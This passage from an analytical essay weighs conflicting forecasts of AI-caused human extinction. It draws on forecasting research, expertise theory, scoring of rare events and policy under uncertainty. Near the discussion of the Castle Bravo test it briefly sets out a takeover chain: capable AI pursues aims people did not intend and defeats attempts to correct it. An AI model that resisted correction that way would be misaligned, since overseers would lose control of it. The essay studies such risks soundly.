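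Those researchers provide a check on the tournament's experts, because the survey contacted them for their conference papers, not for an interest in extinction. Their median estimate was 5%, compared with 3% for the tournament experts. The comparison is loose, because the survey's question was broader and had no deadline, but it makes it hard to believe that only effective altruists give estimates of this size. However, the broader LEAP panel seems less worried than the 30 specialists of 2022. Selection probably explains some of that gap, but the evidence does not show how much.

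Self-selection may also have affected the superforecasters, with the opposite effect on the gap between the two groups. Three superforecasters declined to take part, telling Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and that they would not enjoy forecasting them. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap is wider than the tournament found. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend weeks estimating them.

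Others attribute the gap to differences in knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If familiarity produces concern, superforecasters may have given low estimates because they had not understood the problem. But people who are already concerned are more likely to read about safety, so the survey cannot show which comes first. In the tournament, superforecasters spent four months with people who knew these ideas well, and their median estimate fell slightly. That counts against the explanation but does not refute it, because some of the discussion was thin.

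Skilled forecasters do not reliably give low estimates either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points due to AI. A few very high answers raise an average more than a median, so the figure may overstate what a typical user believes. Still, it is much closer to the experts' view than to the superforecasters'.

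The groups' answers to other questions suggest that they disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. The gap presumably reflects different views of how quickly businesses and regulators would let new abilities spread.

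A survey after the tournament also suggests that the disagreement was mainly about AGI's effects. When participants were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' was only about 2.3 times as high.

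The particular arguments may rest on a general belief about how fragile the world is. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger points out that this need not be mere temperament, since someone might reasonably think that advanced AI would make wars and engineered diseases more likely. But the pattern resembles the hundred-year forecasts of nuclear war in Tetlock's earlier study, which followed people's general views on deterrence more than their knowledge of weapons. Superforecasters who start from humanity's long survival need strong evidence to go as high as 3%, and experts who start from the observation that nobody has ever lived alongside a more capable species need it to go as low as 0.38%. Nothing that happened by mid-2025 moved either group that far.

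### Using two incompatible numbers

Anyone who needs an estimate of the risk has to decide how to use the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to examine whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He treated them as the best estimates available, but his results depended heavily on which group's he used.

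Karger advises against choosing a number between the two groups' estimates, because both could be too high or both too low. He suggests running a calculation with each group's estimate in turn. If the decision comes out the same, the disagreement does not matter for that purpose, but if it changes, the person deciding should be much less confident in the decision.

When asked to divide an additional $10,000 and 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce different existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each. They disagreed only when they imagined a world that spent nothing on any of these risks and had $50 billion to distribute. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in that scenario and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more neglected in 2022. Someone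 who put the danger from AI at 0.38% could therefore still have thought it the best use of the next dollar.

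## Do findings about ordinary political events apply to risks without precedent?

People who apply Tetlock's results to distant dangers tend to draw one of two opposite conclusions. Some argue that if political experts barely beat chance on events five years away, experts must do worse on events fifty years away, and worst of all on events that have never happened. Others argue that forecasting an election is a different task from judging whether a new technology could kill everyone, so a poor record on elections is little evidence of how well experts judge extinction risks.

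Both arguments depend on why the political experts did badly. The argument from decline works only if the main problem was how far ahead they were forecasting, and that problem gets steadily worse as forecasts reach further. The argument from difference works only if whatever went wrong in politics is absent, or at least no worse, when the danger is new.

### When experience produces skill

The best-known account of when expert judgment can be trusted is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career exposing errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next, and people must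 have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse because failing buildings give signs and the commander has seen many fires. A stock trader can't predict a share price this way because the price already reflects public information.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by comparing occupations. He found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than people's behaviour, when the task was repetitive, and when they could break the problem into parts. In his theory, competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge of the subject, so a person can know a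 great deal and still judge badly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. A machine-learning researcher who runs experiments every week has probably learned to sense which ones will work, but none of those experiments shows whether AI will kill everyone. Success at the familiar task can make the researcher overconfident about the unfamiliar one, and they can't tell which task they are facing by how certain they feel.

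The table applies the two conditions to tasks that range from the routine to the unprecedented.

| Task | How regular are the causes? | When do experts learn if they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a burning building will collapse | Very | Within minutes or hours |
| Whether it will rain tomorrow | Fairly | The next day |
| Whether a government will fall within a year | Weakly | Within a year |
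| Whether a suspected state will test a nuclear weapon within 25 years | Moderately | After years or decades |
| Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | Unknown | In 2100, or never |

The argument from decline is right about feedback. An extinction forecast offers less chance to learn than any forecast in Tetlock's studies. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that superforecasters have the same problem as specialists, because questions that take many years to resolve allow few rounds of predicting, checking and improving.

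Nobody knows how little regularity forecasters of extinction have to work with, but there may be some. Kahneman and Klein were much more definite about long-term political forecasting, which they classed as a "zero-validity" environment and called "simply impossible". To show why, they asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

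That verdict goes beyond the evidence Kahneman and Klein cite. Tetlock's study doesn't show that experts are no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, as they claim. Most of his questions reached no further than five years, the non-specialists were accomplished professionals, and the only laypeople he tested did worse. Kahneman and Klein also infer from the experts' failure that history is too complex to forecast. But experts would also fail if history were moderately regular and feedback came too slowly for anyone to learn the patterns, which would breach Kahneman and Klein's own second condition. Thirteen years later, the scoring of the 25-year forecasts showed that specialists could do well on nuclear proliferation, where causes are more regular than they are for borders.

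No method will help if a subject has no regularity, but if it has some regularity and poor feedback, a checklist or a formal model might help where experience can't. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms where cues are weak, because an algorithm applies them consistently. But they add that building one requires a body of similar cases, and a risk without precedent has none.

Their conditions are also about intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Someone who just says "about 10%" is making such a judgment, even if it draws on years of study. If they instead set out premises and derive a conclusion, other people can check each step. The missing feedback is therefore a stronger reason to doubt an expert's bare number than to doubt the expert's argument.

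### What carries over from politics

Experts did about as well as random guessing on particular questions in particular decades, so there is no reason to expect the same score in another subject, whether the forecasts look five years ahead or fifty. The argument from decline is wrong to the extent that it relies on that score as a starting point from which accuracy can only fall. The proliferation experts could tell future nuclear states from the rest almost as well 25 years ahead as five.

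The political experts were overconfident, they gave too much weight to detailed scenarios, and many of them held on to theories that had failed. These are habits of thought, and anyone who expects them to disappear when the subject is extinction needs to explain what would remove them. The usual remedy is feedback, which forecasts about extinction lack. Pointing out that extinction differs from ordinary political events is therefore a weak defence of experts, because the differences mostly make these errors harder to correct.

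These habits can make estimates too high or too low. Dwelling on vivid scenarios tends to make a danger look too likely, while overconfidence can make someone too sure that it will happen or, just as easily, that it won't.

The argument from difference also applies to superforecasters. If accuracy on short-range questions is little evidence of accuracy about extinction, nobody can cite the superforecasters' excellent records as a reason to prefer their 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%. Tetlock and colleagues even ask whether success in ordinary tournaments might be a handicap, though they have no data on this. The best forecasters may be adapted to events that cluster around a normal level. Wars may instead follow a power law, in which a few extreme cases dwarf all the others, so the next world war could kill ten or a hundred times as many people as the last one. A forecaster trained on ordinary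 outcomes might not see such a war coming.

For AI, the answer may differ from one part of the problem to another. Armstrong and Sotala compared the task of predicting when human-level AI will arrive with conditions like Shanteau's and concluded that it is "simply not suited for good expert performance". That reasoning does not depend on the spreadsheet they misread. AI Impacts reached a milder conclusion, that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative. Sarma and colleagues find regularity in some inputs to such predictions, including trends in computing power and scaling laws, which are measured relations between the resources used to train a model and its performance. An expert can reasonably use these trends to estimate what AI will be able to do in three years, but they provide no evidence about what such a system would do to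 people or how governments would respond to it.

### One risk with two base rates

Forecasters who distrust their intuitions usually start from a base rate. To calculate it, they have to choose a reference class, and most events belong to several.

The base rate for Egypt testing a nuclear weapon within 25 years of the end of the Cold War depends on which states it is compared with. Egypt was on Tetlock's lists of suspected states, where five of the 42 entries ended in a test, a base rate of 12%. If the two lists had each included all of the world's roughly 200 states, those five would have been out of about 400 entries, a base rate of just over 1%. Both rates come from correct counts of real events, but the first is nearly ten times the second.

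The proliferation experts' average for Egypt was 4%, between the two rates. Which rate to use depends on whether Egypt resembled Pakistan and North Korea in the ways that lead a state to build a bomb. More counting cannot settle that, because it is a judgment about causes, and forecasters use base rates partly to avoid such judgments. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. It affects every forecast to some degree, but it does less harm when many cases resolve, because researchers can then check which class would have predicted best.

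They can't run that comparison for a danger that has never occurred. Suppose two people want a base rate for human extinction caused by AI. One counts the roughly 3,000 centuries our species has survived, which suggests a risk well below 0.1% per century. The other counts human species that shared the world with a more capable one. Neanderthals and several others did, and all of them are extinct, although researchers still dispute how far *Homo sapiens* was to blame. The first person can object that AI systems don't compete with us for food and shelter, and the second that none of those 3,000 centuries contained advanced AI. Both objections are reasonable, and no outcome has yet provided evidence for or against either reference class.

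The two people could average their figures, but the result would depend on the weights they chose. Such an estimate still rests on a judgment of similarity, even if it looks more objective than an expert's hunch because it starts from a count. The expert may be better placed to make that judgment than a generalist who is good with base rates.

### How little a century of survival would prove

People usually settle a dispute between forecasters by waiting and scoring them, but for rare events the wait is very long. For example, one forecaster could put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3% per century and another at 0.38%. These are the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, with the period treated as a full century.

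The first forecaster gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving the century, and the second gave it 99.62%. If there is no extinction, the odds shift towards the second forecast by a factor of 99.62/97, or about 1.03. Someone who began the century equally confident in the two forecasts would end it 50.7% confident in the second. Scoring them every year would not help, since the hundred yearly factors multiply to the same 1.03.

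A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, shifting the odds towards the higher forecast by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9. If someone could run the same trial on many independent planets, multiplying the factors from all the trials would give the overall shift in the odds. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, so the average gain in log odds per trial, in favour of whichever forecaster is right, is as follows:

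| True chance | Average gain per trial | Trials needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 × ln(7.9) − 0.97 × ln(1.027) ≈ 0.036 | about 80 |
| 0.38% | 0.9962 × ln(1.027) − 0.0038 × ln(7.9) ≈ 0.019 | about 160 |

The last column is ln(20), about 3, divided by the average gain. With one planet and one trial per century, 80 trials would take 8,000 years and 160 would take 16,000. The real series would also end at the first extinction, so the forecaster who said 0.38% is the only one living people could ever vindicate, and that would take 113 centuries without a catastrophe.

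Scientists who forecast other rare events can test their forecasts better because they have far more trials. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates 2,000 to 20,000 small units, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and tests how often a scoring rule can distinguish two competing forecasts. It recommends running this check before looking at any observations, to find out whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. A dispute about extinction would fail this check because it has only one unit.

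If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy, as *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) explains. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes research on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, which found that those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. The researchers concluded that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

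People can score forecasts of human extinction only for periods in which it did not happen, because someone must survive to do the scoring. Forecasters who never predict extinction will therefore get the best scores.

Better scoring rules can't remove this difficulty, because they can only weigh the evidence that exists. Statisticians have designed rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes while still rewarding honest forecasts, but *Forecaster's Dilemma* finds in simulations that they add little power to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

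### Replaying history with a nuclear war

The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show how much a forecaster's reputation can depend on a single event. Tetlock and colleagues scored the 10-year and 25-year forecasts against actual history, which had no nuclear war, and against two imagined histories in which one broke out. The table gives the scores averaged over the two horizons, with lower scores being better.

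| History | Experts' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Experts' log score | Generalists' log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| War by 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

The proliferation experts outperformed the generalists, with a Brier score about a sixth as large. If a war had come by 2007, the same forecasts would have made the experts the worse group, by more than their actual lead. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows logically, because whenever leading forecasters take a danger less seriously than other people do, their scores will suffer badly if it occurs.

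The sixfold difference also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A quarter-century of peace favours the experts' average forecast of 11% over the generalists' 18% by only 1.09 to 1 (0.89/0.82). Much of the generalists' score of 0.06 came from disagreement among themselves. If they had all given the group's average answer, their score would have been about 0.025.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scores for dangers of this kind because these scores discourage forecasters from carelessly assigning a probability of zero. But in each of the three histories, the group that does better under the Brier score also does better under the log score, so changing the rule does not help decide which group understood the danger better.

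History can't be rerun, so nobody knows whether the risk of nuclear war after 1997 was 5% a year or, as Tetlock and colleagues put it, a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%, so the peace could easily have been luck. The proliferation results are more reliable because they covered several countries with different outcomes, while the question about nuclear war had only one outcome.

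### Knowing a mechanism that has never operated

Defenders of long-range warnings reply that a person who understands how something works can estimate the risk of failure without having seen it fail. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, although it has never done so. They calculate its path from a theory of gravity and measurements of its position, speed and mass, rather than relying on a count of past collisions.

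The space shuttle *Challenger* shows that this can work for dangers too. By January 1986 shuttles had flown 24 times and returned safely every time, so the obvious base rate for losing one was zero. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching on an unusually cold morning, because they feared the cold would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals and let hot gas escape. NASA launched anyway, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the engineers' warning differs from today's warnings about AI only in degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials behind them either.

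But the difference in degree is large. The engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights and could test rubber in the cold. They were predicting how a part they had helped to design would behave the next morning. People remember *Challenger* because the warning came true. Engineers who object to launches that go well don't become famous, so one case can't show how often such warnings are right.

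Three decades earlier, people with an even better grasp of the underlying science badly underestimated a danger. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, American physicists exploded a new kind of hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. They expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got about 15. Their theory of nuclear reactions was sound, but their model of this bomb left out a reaction involving the more common form of lithium in the fuel. They had assumed this lithium would contribute almost nothing, but it added greatly to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

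Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for such mistakes. A calculated risk, they argue, is the chance of disaster on the assumption that the calculation's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report gives the chance of a disaster as one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

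A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They look for flaws in the theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. The error in Castle Bravo was in the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones.

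Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the actual risk. It shows only that the physicist's argument, if sound, rules the disaster out.

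The correction usually raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom rests on an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it is, the overall figure falls to about 90%. For estimates in between, the effect depends on the risk assumed if the argument fails. If the reasoning behind the superforecasters' 0.38% also has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it is, the overall figure rises to 1.3%. But this last calculation may count the same doubt twice, because a forecaster who states an overall belief should already have included the chance of being mistaken, which a physicist's calculation leaves out.

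People can therefore understand a mechanism without precedent, but how well they understand it depends on the theory behind it. Scientists have tested gravity for centuries, and engineers could check the physics of rubber seals in a laboratory. Armstrong and Sotala call causal models a luxury outside the hard sciences, and most of the reasoning about how AI might escape human control is still outside them. It has no settled equations from which anyone could derive 3% or 0.38%. It relies on a chain of steps: people must build systems far more capable than themselves, those systems must pursue aims that people did not intend, attempts to correct them must fail, and the result must be fatal to nearly everyone. Researchers can experiment on the second and third steps with existing systems. The last step depends on machines that nobody has built and on how people would fight back, so the experts'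 knowledge of it is closer to that of the bomb designers of 1954 than to that of the astronomers.

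## Does a poor forecasting record take away experts' authority?

People who distrust warnings about AI often cite Tetlock. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes his work to show that domain experts consistently overestimate the risks in their field and that accuracy decays rapidly as horizons lengthen. The proliferation experts in his 25-year study are a counterexample to both claims, since they raised fewer false alarms than the generalists and could still pick out future nuclear states 25 years ahead. But a sceptic can make a better argument that needs neither claim:

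1. Experts have epistemic authority on a question only if their judgments about it are reliable.
2. Other people can credit experts with reliability only if a record shows it.
3. On distant risks without precedent, the experts' record is poor or missing.
4. Therefore, nobody has reason to treat experts as authorities on those risks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the experts has to find fault with at least one of them.

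### Reliable about what?

People can be reliable about a danger without being able to predict when it will happen, but the argument treats reliability as accuracy in forecasting the event itself. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of the Arab uprisings of 2011, which surprised governments everywhere. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that his analysts had known about the forces that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt, but not what would trigger a regime's collapse or when. Those forces had existed for decades. An analyst who predicted a revolution every year would have had a terrible Brier score but would have been right that the regimes were fragile.

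Scientists can't predict the time and place of an earthquake, and Gardner and Tetlock think they may never be able to. Yet an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people in 2011, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before killed hundreds of thousands. Gardner and Tetlock attribute the difference to New Zealand's buildings, which engineers had designed to withstand an earthquake whenever it came. Those engineers deserved a hearing even though they couldn't have predicted the year. They had also seen how buildings behave in many earlier earthquakes, an advantage specialists in AI catastrophe lack.

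Experts' authority also depends on how they compare with whatever people would rely on instead. Laypeople have forecast worse than experts wherever Tetlock and his colleagues compared them. Gardner and Tetlock therefore reject the "populist know-nothingism" that some readers draw from Tetlock's results.

Even the best available guess may be too poor to use. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes." An official who must fill in a probability of extinction is in a similar position, and getting the number from an expert doesn't make it informative.

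### Can anything but a record show reliability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most thorough case against using experts' probability estimates. They recognize three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past cases, deducing it from a trusted theory, or pointing to the forecaster's record. Estimates of asteroid risk can be justified without a record of forecasting extinctions, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. A sceptic therefore can't insist on a forecasting record in every case, but can still reject estimates supported by neither a record nor a well-tested theory.

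For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither. Some researchers have tried to deduce when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of that AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations from the 2022 tournament's participants, they found hardly any quantitative models of the danger and mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

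They also argue that no realistic record could show that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that he never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

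Those numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck can outweigh a small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true chances spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under either score. The exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle. But the whole 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and even a thousand questions about other kinds of unlikely events wouldn't show whether the skill carried over to extinction.

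Goldman describes four kinds of evidence, besides track record, that a layperson can use to judge experts. The table shows how well each of the five helps someone choose between the AI experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

| Evidence | What it offers | Why it does not settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Listeners can see which objections go unanswered | Four months of debate did not bring the groups together |
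| Agreement among experts | Surveys include researchers with no special interest in extinction | Experts disagree widely, and many may rely on the same few arguments |
| Credentials | Evidence that someone understands AI systems | No significant relation to accuracy in Tetlock's first study |
| Interests and biases | Grounds for suspecting a particular witness | Companies can profit from alarm and from reassurance |
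| Track records | Experts did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks | Accuracy was unrelated to views about extinction |

Agreement among experts is easy to overrate when they haven't reached their views independently. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't. If ten experts independently decide to give a warning, together they multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them just adopt the tenth's view, the ten warnings only double the odds. Real communities fall somewhere in between. *Ingroup Deference*, an essay from within effective altruism, notes that the movement has an unusual distribution of beliefs about whether AI will kill everyone, and questions whether its members should defer to one another.

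Credentials, interests and track records therefore don't help a layperson choose between the two figures, 3% and 0.38%, and agreement helps only a little. Arguments are the most useful of the five, although a layperson is badly placed to judge them. He or she can at least break an argument into steps and ask specialists about the steps they have studied. This gives some idea of whether the danger is plausible, but it doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

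### Is the record poor, or only missing?

A poor forecasting record would be evidence that experts' estimates are wrong, but they have no record on extinction, which isn't evidence either way. To argue that the estimates are too high, critics therefore have to examine the estimates themselves.

In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines leading estimates of existential risk one at a time, covering climate change, a report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and engineered diseases. He is sceptical of these estimates but not of expertise as such. On diseases, he appealed to experts, writing that they widely believe the existential risk this century is quite low. A reader complained that his evidence for this consensus came from only a few groups of researchers. They disagreed about which experts to believe, but both assumed that expert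 opinion counts. Thorstad accepts that even a 1% chance of extinction this century would be terrifying, but he thinks the true figure is much lower.

The highest estimates are also suspect because of a statistical effect called the "optimizer's curse", which the blogger titotal models in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (2026). Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%, and an analyst's estimates are always ten times too high or ten times too low, equally often. The analyst will almost certainly overestimate at least one danger, so the highest estimate will be 1%. Singling out the largest estimate therefore turns random errors into systematic exaggeration. This is a good reason to lower the estimate for whichever risk ranks highest, such as AI in Ord's list, but the size of the correction depends on the size of the errors, which nobody has measured.

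*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. But *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, a review of methods for quantifying existential risk, found that people who study these risks still often cite claims based on poor versions of a method when better versions exist.

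Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up. Because the log score penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily, they think an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of their range. They acknowledge in a footnote that the rule actually rewards giving the mean of the forecaster's range of possible answers. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the middle value is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. A government weighing the danger against the cost of reducing it needs the mean, because the 10% possibility accounts for nearly all the expected deaths. An estimate well above someone's middle guess is therefore not necessarily an exaggeration.

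Thorstad also disputes what people infer from high risk estimates. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) argues that believing the risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple model, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 99v if the risk is 1% and 9v if it is 10%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises that value by f × v in both cases. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now, but also that the people saved can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel.

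The result changes if the danger is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing, as many people who worry about AI believe. They then need evidence for both the present danger and the fall. The model also concerns the value of the distant future. For people alive today, a higher risk still means more lives to save. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that many calculations ignore background risk, the other dangers that could end humanity after it has escaped the one under discussion.

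### Doubt applies to reassurance too

If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can say that it is negligible. In Tetlock's first study, 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, so confident dismissals can also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI, without claiming to know that the risk is tiny. They argue that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and for that reason they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger.

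That is a reasonable rule about coercion, but they do not keep to it. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this later. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. A claim that a policy raises the probability of extinction needs support just as much as a claim that the probability is 10%.

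The burden of proof can also fall on people who build a dangerous technology, because they expose everyone else to it, and a reasonable person can reject that too. Governments require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and do not have to prove first that it is harmful. Forecasting records have little bearing on whether AI is more like a new drug or a new book, which is a question about values and precedent.

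Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what a probability of AI catastrophe assumes about efforts to prevent one. Scientists can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no obvious "do nothing" case, because the companies that build it work on making it controllable just to have a product that does what customers want. Two experts who give 3% and 0.38% may disagree partly because they assume different amounts of safety work.

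A government can sometimes act well without settling on one estimate of a risk. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by a thousandth of its size. The table shows the result for three estimates of that risk, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. The lowest estimate is a figure Narayanan and Kapoor use as an illustration.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
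|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240,000 | about $42,000 |
| 0.38% | about 30,000 | about $330,000 |
| One in a million | 8 | $1.25 billion |

If a government will pay $10 million to prevent a death, the programme is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about one in 8,000. The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters doesn't change that conclusion, though a sceptic who thinks the risk could easily be one in a million could still reasonably object. The calculation also assumes that the programme works, and nobody's forecasting record supports that assumption.

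Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already work without agreed probabilities. They prepare for a war over Taiwan, whatever its exact likelihood, because it is plausible and would be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Precaution has to stop somewhere, however. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, then any risk above zero justifies any sacrifice, and evidence about the size of the risk becomes irrelevant. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, suggest a threshold of plausibility below which a danger gets no special attention. They also stress that responses to a danger can be dangerous. The threat of nuclear war gave American presidents sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and one study of natural disasters found that more people died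 where governments used more emergency powers, even allowing for the size of the disaster. (Governments that manage disasters badly may simply reach for those powers more often.)

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, the book version of the review of methods, opens with Carl Sagan's statement that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters". Sagan was introducing his own warning that a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet, although the line sounds sceptical of such warnings. High stakes make both false alarms and missed threats more harmful.

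Doubt about the risk estimates does little to settle policy, because critics who share that doubt recommend different things. Cremer and Kemp complain that people who study existential risk rarely ask how to stop dangerous technologies, and they want bans and moratoriums back among the options. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also distrust the estimates, want governments to reject restrictions on AI development.

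### Predicting what people will do

A government could estimate a danger perfectly and still not know how to reduce it. Friedman's *Power without Knowledge* defines a technocracy as a political system that aims to solve, mitigate or prevent people's social and economic problems. Its laws work by changing behaviour, so it needs to predict how people will react to them. Gunn's *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory* (2020) lists the four things Friedman thinks such a government must know: how large a problem is, what causes it, whether a solution will work, and what the solution will cost.

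Friedman argues that people act on their own interpretations of their situation, and that these differ too much for anyone to predict them reliably. For example, a law might require a licence to train very large AI models. A machine-learning specialist may know exactly how large a dangerous model is, but whether companies comply, move abroad or split a large model into smaller ones depends on how hundreds of executives and officials understand the law. An extinction forecast concerns at most the first item on Friedman's list.

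Friedman also gives a reason to distrust the well informed. People notice and remember information that fits what they already believe, so someone who has absorbed a lot of information may only have become more certain. He calls this the spiral of conviction, and it would explain why Tetlock's hedgehogs did worse in their own fields. But Friedman does not conclude that the public should decide instead. He argues that ordinary voters tend to think solutions are obvious and leaders need only good intentions and strong wills, so they overlook that a policy might backfire. He describes the choice between dogmatic experts and such voters as a Hobson's choice.

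Friedman's critics doubt that the problem is so fundamental. Julian Reiss, a philosopher, sees no barrier in principle to better predictions of behaviour, and expects experts to go on disagreeing because their facts are entangled with their values. Another critic objects that Friedman offers no evidence that differences in people's ideas cause more failures than familiar problems such as missing data. According to Gunn, Friedman accepts that nobody can know whether the mistakes technocrats make will outweigh the problems they solve.

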